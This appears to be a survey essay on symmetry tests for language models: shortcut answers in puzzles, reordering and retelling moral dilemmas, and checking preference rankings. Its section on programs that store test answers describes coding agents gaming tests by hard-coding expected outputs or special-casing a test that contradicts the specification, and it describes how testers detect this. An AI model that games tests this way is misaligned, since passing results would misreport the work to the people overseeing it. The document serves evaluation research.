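Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to hide their shortcuts, because the disguised lists look like valid rules. A simpler explanation is that the models are following the puzzle's instruction to answer in the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body". The test checks only the final answer, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. GPT-5's reasoning might help, but OpenAI doesn't make it available.

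### Programs that store the answers to their tests

Computer programs can contain the same kind of table. Suppose a function should add two numbers, and its tests check that 47 and 38 give 85 and that 20 and 5 give 25. A program can pass by using an "if" statement for each pair to return the expected sum, without adding anything. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) counts a chain of "if" statements like this as cheating, because it passes the listed tests without solving the problem in general. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists programs that branch on sample inputs or expected outputs among the ways coding agents exploit their tests.

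Renaming variables would not expose such a program, because the table depends on the input values, so the tester has to change those instead. *TestJack* (2026) recommends looking for values that appear in both the program and its tests, then slightly changing a suspicious input. *EvilGenie* (2025) sets aside a random 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. These methods require the right output for each new input, but a symmetry test sometimes doesn't. The program above has no entry for 38 and 47 in that order, so swapping the inputs would expose it even if the tester didn't know the sum.

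*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses a test that no honest solution should pass. Agents running on models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol received a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted it. In one task, the function had to recognize palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". A program that passes this test probably contains a special case for that sentence. If the program follows the general rule for every other sentence, tests on new sentences would not reveal this one stored exception.

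## Testing moral judgment by reordering and retelling

Sums and train puzzles have right answers that a program can check. Many moral questions have no agreed answer, so testers have often used human opinion as the answer key. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments, which may reveal little about the reasoning that real use requires. A symmetry test can work without an answer key as long as something must stay fixed when the question changes.

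### Judging like cases alike

The symmetry usually proposed for moral judgment is that cases alike in all relevant respects should get the same verdict. If Ann did wrong by forgetting to drive Ben to the airport, then Carol did wrong by forgetting to drive Dan, unless the cases differ in some other relevant way. For example, Dan might have already told Carol that he would take the train.

People can accept this without believing in general moral rules. Moral particularists, of whom the philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the best known, hold that a fact can count in favor of an action in one case and not in another. If Ann borrowed a book from Ben, that is normally a reason to give it back to him, but not if Ben stole it from a library. A particularist therefore won't infer from one borrowed book what to do with the next. But if two cases match in every respect, including whether the book was stolen,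 no difference remains that could make returning it right in one and wrong in the other.

The demand to give the same verdict on cases that are alike in relevant respects is hard to apply when people disagree about which respects are relevant. A retelling test mostly avoids this problem because it uses the same case twice. If the verdict changes with the telling, and the telling carries no evidence, then something other than the case affected the verdict, which is a fault in the judgment whatever one thinks about moral rules.

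When reordering or retelling changes a model's moral judgment, this is weaker evidence about the mechanism than a symmetry violation in arithmetic. Everyone agrees that the intended solution to addition problems is a general procedure, but people dispute whether the same is true in ethics. A judge who compares each new case with well-understood earlier ones is using something like a case table, and many people consider that a respectable method. A violation therefore doesn't show that the model needed a rule and lacked one.

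Some dilemmas are also so evenly balanced that a sensible judge could go either way. A model may then split its verdicts even when the wording stays the same, which is one more reason to measure the noise floor. (A different kind of consistency concerns whole sets of choices, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests it for moral values.)

### Swapping the options

The simplest test keeps the description of each option and changes only the order or the labels. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) uses this test on scenarios based on the Moral Machine, an experiment about self-driving cars. A car's brakes fail, and the model has to choose who dies. In one scenario, Case 1 kills three elderly pedestrians crossing on a red light, and Case 2 kills a man, a woman and a boy inside the car.

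Kazuhiro Takemoto had earlier used such scenarios to infer what models value. Oh and Demberg found that his program distributed the options unevenly between Case 1 and Case 2. In choices between people and pets, Case 1 saved the pets about three-quarters of the time. A model that always picked Case 1 would therefore have seemed to prefer pets to people, and it would have seemed to prefer the old to the young for the same reason.

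Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and then made several changes that shouldn't matter. The table shows what percentage of the time each change altered the model's choice.

| Model | Labels swapped | Cases swapped | Labels changed to A and B | Separator bars added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 65.0 | 51.7 | 53.2 | 25.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.0 | 78.2 | 38.3 | 11.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 38.8 | 43.1 | 36.4 | 28.2 |
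| Llama3.1-70B | 36.7 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 10.9 |

The first test swaps the labels but leaves the descriptions in place, so the first description is called Case 2. The second test swaps the descriptions and leaves the labels in their usual order. Mistral-7B usually chose the same description when the labels were swapped and switched to the other when the descriptions were swapped, as a model would if it mostly picked the same position regardless of which description was there.

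Part of each figure is noise, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.6, which can change a choice even when the prompt stays the same. The table has no column for exact repeats, but the mildest change, adding separator bars, gives a rough upper limit on the noise. It altered 11 percent of Llama3.1-70B's choices, so noise probably doesn't account for all of the 19 percent that changed when the cases swapped places.

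Position and labels determined so many of the smaller models' choices that those choices are weak evidence about any moral views, whether memorized or worked out. The results don't establish Oh and Demberg's broader conclusion that Llama2-7B lacks moral reasoning capabilities in these scenarios. They also report high accuracy across the different prompts in scenarios that weren't dilemmas, so the models could respond to the content when one option was clearly better.

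### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, varied the claim the model had to judge. In one of their 14 dilemmas, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just done a job for a store that would be easy to rob. The model reads either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store" and has to agree or disagree. In the notation used earlier, g adds the "not" and g′ swaps "agree" and "disagree".

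Two further versions mention the goal, such as "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". These change more than the word "not", so they are a less exact test. Sixteen models answered each version of each dilemma 30 times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 26,880 answers.

Elkins and Chun counted a model as endorsing the action if it agreed with a "should" claim or disagreed with a "should not" claim. The table gives the percentage of endorsements.

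| Models | "Should" | "Should not" | "Should not", with the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 small open models | 24 | 77 | 100 |
| 8 US commercial models | 25 | 34 | 57 |
| 4 Chinese models | 37 | 21 | 44 |

The jump from 24 to 77 percent seems to come from a tendency to disagree with either wording, rather than from a reversal of moral opinion. The small models disagreed with "should" 76 percent of the time and with "should not" 77 percent of the time. This tendency resembles Mistral-7B's tendency to pick one position.

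Disagreeing with both claims isn't a contradiction, because both are false if robbing the store is permissible but not required. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this but set it aside because human coders found only one answer in 198 that called the action permissible but not required. That is weak evidence, because the models had to answer "agree" or "disagree" before giving any reasons. The prompt also contained no question and didn't define agreement, so "disagree" after "He should not rob the store" could have meant disapproval of the robbery.

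The human coding suggests that something like this happened fairly often. Of the 102 coded answers that the automatic count treated as endorsements, the coders judged that 39 were not, and in 25 of those the reasoning opposed the action. By the coders' count, support for the actions across all models was 34 percent under "should" and 26 percent under "should not". The automatic count, averaged over the 16 models, rose from about 28 to 42 percent. Elkins and Chun conclude from the coding that the instability is real but that the automatic count exaggerates it. With only 198 coded answers, the drop from 34 to 26 percent could easily be due to chance, and it doesn't show models turning in favor of robbery.

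Elkins and Chun also report that the swings grew at temperature zero, and conclude that random sampling doesn't explain them. But as with the swapped sums, temperature zero can exaggerate a modest effect. Comparing two versions of Grok 4.1 is more useful. The largest swing across the four wordings was 47 percentage points without reasoning and 20 points with it. Reasoning before answering may help a model parse the "not".

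### Retelling 2,939 quarrels

Retelling a whole story cleanly is harder than adding a "not", but it is closer to what happens when people ask for advice. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts dated from January to March 2025, chosen to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B each decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict.

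Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 11 altered versions of each post. Three made surface edits by removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail such as the weather, or adding an irrelevant detail. Two retold the story from a different point of view or in a different voice, and six added a persuasive cue. Two reviewers read 100 altered posts and judged that all kept the core conflict, though 6 percent had some other flaw.

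The table shows how often a verdict differed from the model's majority verdict across three runs on the original post. The last column shows how often those three runs disagreed. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Surface edits | Retellings | Three runs not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 22.8 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 13.4 |
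| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6 | 30.2 | 9.8 |
| All | 7.5 | 24.3 | 8.3 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the last column as the noise floor. Since it runs from 4 to 13 percent, they conclude that the 7.5 percent for surface edits is largely noise. But the two rates use different numbers of answers. Suppose a model wavers between two verdicts on a post and gives the less likely one with probability q. The chance that three runs are not unanimous is

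3q(1 − q),

while the chance that a fourth run on the same text differs from the majority of the first three is

q(1 − q)[1 + 4q(1 − q)].

The second is between one-third and two-thirds of the first. For GPT-4.1, the noise floor to compare with 7.3 percent is therefore between 1.3 and 2.6 percent. DeepSeek's figure for surface edits is within its corrected range of 4.5 to 8.9 percent. The other three models' figures are above their ranges, so surface edits seem to have had a small effect on those models.

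Some of that effect may have been justified. One edit removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, and a reader could well think those details mattered.

The retellings changed 24.3 percent of verdicts, far above the noise floor however it is calculated. In 37.9 percent of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same under the surface edits but changed with the retelling. Across the retellings and the other edits, 58 percent of the changes reversed the judgment of whether the narrator was to blame, which matters to the person asking.

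Edits changed verdicts most often in doubtful cases. Verdicts that nobody was at fault were the least stable, and verdicts against the other party were the most stable. When a model gave different verdicts on repeated runs of the original post, an edit was about twice as likely to change its verdict.

The persuasive cues changed 10.8 percent of verdicts, but many of these cues are not symmetries. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. The edit replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the two versions as factually identical, but only the second reveals an attitude that a judge could reasonably hold against him.

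### Is it still the same case in the third person?

In one of the original posts, the writer kept an old gaming chair that an ex had given them. The third-person version begins with "the main person" dating their partner. Whether keeping the chair was wrong depends on what the two of them did and agreed, not on who reports it. The model is an outsider in both versions and judges the same person. If its verdict changes with the pronouns, two people who behaved identically can get different advice because one of them wrote in the third person.

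One can object again that word choice carries information, as Sher and McKenzie argue. A sensible reader allows for the chance that a first-person narrator, as an interested party, has left out the worst parts, while a third-person account suggests a neutral reporter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that changing the viewpoint can subtly alter how much agency, intent or social distance a story implies, and that these can be morally relevant.

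When a neutral voice told the story, verdicts against the narrator and verdicts against the other party both became less common, while more verdicts blamed everyone or no one. Simple distrust of self-serving narrators would explain the first decline but not the second. The changes could still be reasonable, since a neutral voice might prompt a careful reader to weigh both sides more evenly.

However, most of the instability probably comes from something the two retellings share, not from the change of viewpoint. One retelling kept the first person of the original posts. It only removed the forum's special vocabulary and ended with "Am I at fault?", but it still changed 21.3 percent of verdicts, compared with 27.3 percent for the third-person retelling.

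One possibility is the loss of the forum's style. Verdicts on the forum tend to blame one side, and a model that had learned this from old posts would give more one-sided verdicts to new posts that looked like them, which would be a real dependence on familiar cases. Another possibility is that the instructions differed, since the paper describes them in one place as tailored to each format and in another as identical. A cleaner test would keep the forum's style and the instructions the same, change only the pronouns, and state in both versions that the two parties agree on the facts.

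### Keeping the story and moving the instructions

The dispute about viewpoint doesn't arise if the story's wording stays the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 1,200 of their texts and changed only how they asked for the verdict. One prompt asked for the verdict and then an explanation, another asked for the explanation first, and a third moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task. On average, two of these arrangements gave the same verdict 67.6 percent of the time.

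Asking for an explanation first lets the model reason before it gives a verdict, so some of the changed verdicts could be improvements. Changes caused by moving the same instructions to a different message are harder to defend. Moving the instructions changed 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts on unedited posts, even though GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models on repeated runs.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the arrangement of the task matters more than any feature of how the story is told, but their samples differ too much to establish this. The smaller sample of 1,200 texts was split equally among four kinds of verdict. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts are the most stable. The smaller sample therefore contained a larger share of doubtful cases, which would have increased both the effect of any change and the noise.

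Four models built to reason at length, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, also changed their verdicts, at a rate of 19.4 percent on the same sample. When a model rechecked its conclusion in its written reasoning under all three arrangements, its verdicts agreed 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent when it never rechecked. Rechecking probably didn't cause the disagreement, because different models tended to recheck on the same dilemmas, which suggests that those dilemmas were harder.

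### Training a model to be consistent

If order effects are a symptom of poor moral reasoning, removing them might improve the reasoning. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, to argue better about moral dilemmas, then measured both its order effects and its moral reasoning. The training used 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and compared them in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. A preference that changed with the order counted as a tie, and the training favored the arguments that won.

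They then tested the model on other questions. On 680 ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the options changed 14.3 percent of its verdicts before training and 6.6 percent afterwards. Another test presented each conflict from both parties' points of view. Here g changes the narrator and g′ has to exchange the parties, so a model that sides with whoever is speaking violates the symmetry. The model sided with the narrator both times in 45.3 percent of cases before training and 44.0 percent afterwards.

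Other measures became slightly worse. The model accepted the user's framing of a problem in 7.5 percent of cases, up from 5.2, and chose the right moral for a fable 53.4 percent of the time, down from 56.5.

Some of the improvement under reordering may come from lower noise. The model answered at a temperature of 0.7, and training made it more decisive, so its answers would probably have varied less even with the options in the same order. The improvement also didn't extend to judging pairs of arguments written by people, where the trained model's preference changed with the order in 38.5 percent of pairs, up from 29.9 percent.

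De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues got a similar result without training, by putting four worked examples in the prompt. With randomly chosen examples, order changed only 4.3 percent of verdicts, but the model sided with both narrators in 48.8 percent of cases, slightly more often than before. With examples chosen to discourage this, order changed 2.1 percent of verdicts and the model sided with both narrators in 26.8 percent of cases, but it then accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of posts. The two symmetries evidently test different things, and a tester who only reordered the options would have missed the model's tendency to side with both narrators.

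The study trained only one size of model and ran each of three versions of the method once. All three runs reduced order effects without reducing the tendency to side with the narrator.

### The facsimile problem

In a February 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with other researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, gave the name "facsimile problem" to the general difficulty that a model may imitate moral reasoning without real understanding. As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains it, nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral verdict has the same structure as the reasoning it appears to reflect.

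Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that he separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from the use of it. Moral competence doesn't require a general rule, since a particularist who responded to the morally relevant features of each case would have it.

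Their first proposal is to ask models questions they can't have seen. Models have trained on the standard moral dilemmas and the commentary on them, so they may answer these well from memory. One new question describes a case of artificial insemination that superficially resembles incest but has different ethical implications. If a model rejects the case simply as incest, it has probably matched it to a familiar type.

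The insemination question is a sensitivity test. It changes the case but keeps a familiar surface, which is the reverse of a retelling. Testers need both kinds of test because a model could pass every retelling test by giving the same verdict, or nearly the same reasoning, for every dilemma.

Haas and colleagues also propose systematically varying the details of a question. UAB Reporter (2026), published by co-author Joshua May's university, gives the example of lying to one's spouse. The lie usually stops being wrong if it is part of a surprise party, but it doesn't matter whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model's answer should change with the surprise party but not with the day. The researchers would also vary the labels and the format, since models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

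In another test, described in the news report *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, a model must reason by biomedical ethics in one case and by military rules of engagement in another. Passing would show that the model can apply a stated framework, but it would be weaker evidence of what guides the model's verdicts when nobody specifies one.

These tests require part of the answer key that symmetry tests are meant to avoid, because someone has to decide that the surprise party is relevant and the day of the week is not. Those examples are easy, but Haas and colleagues point out that norms vary between cultures and between fields such as medicine and war. People disagree, for example, about whether it matters morally that a lie protected the family's reputation. A tester can still use such a detail, but counting the response as an error means taking a side in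 that disagreement.

*Measuring AI Accountability* instead challenges the individual steps of a model's argument, on the theory that a model that only imitates moral reasoning should fail to defend them. But a model that gives in to any objection would also fail, even if its original argument was sound. Including some bad objections, which a good reasoner should resist, would help to tell the two apart.

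### Professional philosophers

People violate these symmetries too, including those with years of training in ethics. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave similar dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop it is to push someone into its path. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as the other groups', and it also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

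In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman encouraged some participants to pause and think about other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effects of order and framing, and philosophers who said they were experts on the issues being tested were no less affected.

The order affected the philosophers' verdicts even though they could have stated general principles that bear on these cases. So a change in a model's verdict with the order doesn't by itself show that the model has only memorized cases. Perhaps neither the philosophers nor the models had a settled view of the harder dilemmas, and the order influenced their answers.

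We can't use the philosophers' results to judge whether models are more or less consistent than experts. The philosophers judged one dilemma after another, so the first could influence the second, while the model tests above changed the order or wording within a single question. The 2012 study also compared groups who saw different orders, so it doesn't show how many individuals would have answered differently in another order. For a closer comparison, a tester could give a model the same sequences of dilemmas, each in a single conversation, and compare how much its judgments shift between orders with how much the philosophers' judgments did.

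## Testing preferences by swapping positions and looking for a ranking

There is no correct answer to whether a model should prefer a horse or a kayak, but a tester can check whether its choices are consistent. One test is to ask twice, swapping the order of the options. If the model picks whichever comes first both times, we can't tell which it prefers. Another test is to check whether many separate choices fit a single ranking.

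Suppose a model has to choose between the two items in every pair drawn from a set of 50. A table of verdicts needs an entry for each of the 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. A ranking needs only 50 scores and the rule "choose the item with the higher score". The model still has to store the scores, so a ranking, like Levesque's Book B, combines a small table with a procedure. A 51st item adds one score to the ranking and 50 entries to the table of verdicts.

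### Swaps and cycles

The position and label swaps that Oh and Demberg used on moral dilemmas can also test preferences. A model that prefers the horse should choose it whether the question lists it first or second, and whether it is labeled "A" or "Red".

A table of verdicts would pass both tests if it stored one verdict for each pair, regardless of order. The tester can look for such a table by checking for cycles, such as choosing the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the parrot, and the parrot over the horse. A ranking can't produce a cycle because it is transitive.

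Transitivity is not a symmetry in the sense used so far. A symmetry links two questions, so that the answer to one determines the answer to the other. Choosing the horse over the kayak doesn't determine the choice between the kayak and the parrot. Any two of the three pairwise choices among these items fit some ranking, so a cycle only appears with the third. A cycle shows that the three choices are inconsistent, but not which of them is out of place.

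A set of three items (a triad) has three pairs and eight possible patterns of verdicts, two of which are cycles. A table filled in by coin tosses would therefore have cycles in a quarter of its triads on average. With seven items, only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns fit a ranking, so a random table would fit one about 0.24 percent of the time.

Position bias can produce a perfect ranking by itself. If the tester always lists the items in the same order and the model always picks the first option, the choices will be transitive, but the "ranking" is just the tester's list. Reversing the order of every pair reverses the ranking. A tester who searches for cycles therefore needs to swap positions as well.

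### The case for a real ranking

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models have rankings. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and they combined the answers from both orders of each pair. There were 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only some of them, favoring pairs whose scores seemed close and outcomes they had compared less often.

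They then fitted a random utility model, which treats each choice as a comparison of two noisy scores. In their version, outcome x has an average score μₓ and its own amount of noise σₓ, and the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two outcomes have the same score, the chance is 50 percent. If x scores one point higher and both have a noise of 1, it is 76 percent. Some inconsistency is therefore compatible with a ranking, as long as it looks like noise around fixed scores.

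Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted scores on choices they had not used for fitting. The scores predicted these choices more accurately for more capable models. Cycles were also rarer in more capable models, falling below 1 percent of sampled triads in the largest ones. The scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little when the researchers changed the option labels, the phrasing of the question or its language. The researchers also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest score more than 60 percent of the time.

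The predictions are the strongest part of this evidence, because a table of unrelated verdicts would offer no way to predict a missing entry. The low rate of cycles is less impressive, partly because it depends on how decisive a model is. Suppose a model has a perfect ranking and follows it with probability p on every pair. The chance that three sampled choices form a cycle is

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p),

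which is 9 percent at p = 0.9 and 1 percent at p = 0.99. So the decline could mean that larger models follow their rankings more firmly, not that their rankings are more orderly.

A rough sorting would also be enough to keep cycles rare. A chooser could sort the 500 outcomes into six grades of equal size, from terrible to wonderful, always pick the outcome with the better grade, and toss a coin when the grades are the same. It could only produce a cycle when all three outcomes in a triad had the same grade. That happens in about one in 36 triads, and the coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of those. The cycle rate would be about 0.7 percent, without any ranking inside the grades.

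### Does always picking "A" mean indifference?

One objection to the study is that the models had to choose, so their answers may be weak evidence of what they would do when something was at stake. A person who found both options meaningless would still pick one if told to answer "A" or "B".

Mazeika and colleagues reply to part of this objection. They accept that models often pick the same letter in both orders when the choice is close, but they argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it can't say "neither". Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both orders. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, which counts as a tie in a random utility model. Across many models, the fitted scores predicted choices better with this averaging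 than without it.

The reply shows that a position bias can coexist with a preference, but it doesn't establish indifference. Suppose GPT-4o values the car at $4,000 and being option A is worth an extra $2,000. It would then pick A in both orders when the alternative is $3,000, and the better option in both orders when the alternative is $1,000 or $10,000. The researchers observed this pattern, but in this example the model prefers the car to $3,000, and the position bias hides that preference. The improved predictions don't distinguish between the two explanations either, because averaging removes most of a position bias whatever its cause.

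The reply also doesn't show whether answers to a questionnaire predict what a model does elsewhere. The question about the paintings tests this a little, since it drops the "A" or "B" format, but the choice was still hypothetical.

### Finding a preference that the order hides

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, distinguish a tie from a hidden preference. They call a preference robust if the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature 0. If the choice depends on the order at temperature 0, but the model picks one option more often over many samples at temperature 1, the preference is fragile. If it picks neither option more often, the model is indifferent.

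In the paper's example, option a has a utility of 5, option b has a utility of 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature zero, the model therefore chooses a when a comes first (5.2 against 5.1) and b when b comes first (5.3 against 5).

- With a first, a has 5 + 0.2 = 5.2 against 5.1 for b, so the model picks a.
- With b first, b has 5.1 + 0.2 = 5.3 against 5 for a, so the model picks b.

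Swapping the order of the two options reverses the choice, so each option wins half the time. A tester who saw only these results would conclude that the options are tied.

Suppose a temperature of 1 adds random noise to the first option, spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4. With a first, a wins if the noise is above −0.1, with probability 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. With b first, b wins if the noise is above −0.3, with probability 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. Over both orders, the model picks b in (0.375 + 0.875) / 2 = 62.5 percent of cases. The bonus helps both options equally, so the excess over 50 percent comes from the preference for b.

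Yin and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, using colors for a child's room. For each model, they chose one pair of similar colors at each of four quality levels, for a total of 12 pairs. At temperature zero, the models picked the same position at least 98 percent of the time on all 12. At a temperature of 1, with 50 answers in each order, the models had a statistically significant preference for one color in 8 of the 12 pairs, so the order of the options had overridden a preference in those 8 at temperature zero.

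The researchers had picked pairs because the order mattered on them, so 8 in 12 isn't an estimate of how common fragile preferences are. It does show that an "always A" result often isn't a tie. A tester who can read the probability of each answer, as Miller recommends, can find the same preference without sampling.

The direction of the bias is also evidence against a fixed habit for breaking ties. The models tended to pick the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, for resumes as well as colors. Mazeika and colleagues had found that a model's bias usually went the same way in all its close choices, toward "A" for GPT-4o and "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the bias changes with the quality of the options, a tester can't measure it on one set of questions and subtract it from the results of another.

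Swapping two options is not enough when there are three. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini always picked whichever of three mediocre colors was in the middle position, so Yin and colleagues used all six orders. They also found a name bias, which amounts to a failed relabeling test. Claude 3 Haiku chose the applicant called Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 comparisons, although they had assigned each name to each resume equally often.

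### Seven moral principles in 60 sets of choices

*Do large language models rank moral values?* looks for rankings in models' choices between two wrongs. One option might be a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and the other an American ambassador joking in Britain about how stupid Americans are. The first violates a principle of physical care and the second a principle of loyalty. The study covers seven principles, which make 21 pairs. The researchers wrote each pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 12 sets of 21 choices for each of five models.

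The results contain no sampling noise because they come directly from the model's probabilities for the answers "1" and "2". A set fits one ranking if the model favors the higher-ranked violation at least half the time on every pair. A stricter test requires at least 90 percent. A third test checks whether the set could come from a mixture of rankings, where the model picks one of several rankings at random for each choice. The last column of the table counts the severity levels at which both orders gave the same ranking or the same cycles.

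| Model | One ranking (of 12) | One ranking at 90% (of 12) | Mixture (of 12) | Same in both orders (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

A random table would fit a ranking in well under one set out of 60, so 36 out of 60 is a stronger result than the study suggests. The test is also strict, because a single cycle among the 35 triads in a set fails it. Of the 24 sets that failed, 15 contained only one cycle. The published results list 39 cycles among 2,100 triads, or just under 2 percent. That isn't far from the rate below 1 percent in *Utility Engineering*, especially since the violations being compared here were similar in severity and the choices between them were closer.

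The order of presentation is a more serious problem. At 26 of the 30 severity levels, reversing the pairs changed the ranking or the cycles. Some of these changes are small. At the highest severity, GPT-5.2's two rankings differ only in the order of two neighboring principles, which a single close comparison can reverse.

In five cases, Grok, Gemini or Llama fits a ranking in both orders, and each time the reversal flips between 17 and 20 of the 21 pairs. This looks like a strong position bias, but it could also be a mistake in matching the reversed answers to the situations, which would turn a sensible ranking upside down. A model that always picked the same position would reproduce the order of the tester's list. In the original order, all five rankings instead resemble GPT-5.2's, with physical harm first or second and disloyalty last. Unless the list happened to follow a similar order,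 a matching mistake seems at least as likely as position bias. The researchers have published the probabilities, so this should be easy to check. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek don't show the pattern, but the order still changed their results at 8 of 12 severity levels.

### How averaging can create a ranking

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, the results for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. The four rankings were very similar, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the models shared a stable moral hierarchy.

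For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking appears in none of the 12 sets. The paper's results show GPT-5.2's averaged ranking at one severity level, in both orders, although the paper claims it never appears.

Averaging makes the mixture test easier to pass. The average of several mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture, so a model that passes in every set also passes on average. A model can also pass on average after failing in every set, as Gemini did with all 12. This is partly because averaging conflicting answers pulls the probabilities toward 50 percent. A model at exactly 50 percent on every pair passes, because an even mixture of all 5,040 rankings gives the same probabilities.

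Averaging two sets of choices can also produce results that fit no ranking, even when each set fits one. The paper gives an example with three items, x, y and z. In one set, the model chooses x over y 90 percent of the time, y over z 60 percent, and x over z 90 percent, which fits the ranking x, y, z. In the other set, the figures are 20, 90 and 0 percent, which fits y, z, x. The averages are 55, 75 and 45 percent, so the model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x more often than not.

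An averaged ranking may still describe a real general tendency, such as treating physical harm as more serious than disloyalty. But people had rated the examples of physical harm as more severe than those of disloyalty at every level, so the ranking could reflect how severe the examples were rather than which principles they involved. An average also can't show that the model used this ranking to answer any particular question. The same caution applies to *Utility Engineering*, which combines both orders before fitting its scores.

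All five models answered without reasoning, because the researchers needed the probability of the first token. The researchers leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more orderly.

### One noisy ranking or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open models, including some that reason before answering, such as GPT-OSS 20B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In four tasks with 50 items each, the models compared the populations of American cities, the half-lives of isotopes, the funniness of jokes, and people whom a self-driving car might sacrifice. The researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and four wordings, with random letters as labels.

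They wanted to know whether one ranking plus noise could explain the inconsistencies. If the noise is independent and equally large for every item, the chance of choosing a over b depends only on the gap between their scores. The gap between a and c is at least as large as the gaps on the way from a to b and from b to c, so

P(a over c) ≥ max[P(a over b), P(b over c)]

whenever both probabilities on the right are at least one-half. If a model chooses a over b 60 percent of the time and b over c 70 percent, it should choose a over c at least 70 percent of the time. If it does so only 65 percent of the time, the shortfall is 5 points.

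Random variation between samples also produces shortfalls, so Chawla and colleagues simulated the shortfalls that a single noisy ranking would produce. The observed shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for every model and task, even within a single wording and order. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to about 9 points, for OLMo 3 7B on whom to sacrifice. Position bias and differences in wording therefore can't be the whole explanation, and neither can the absence of reasoning.

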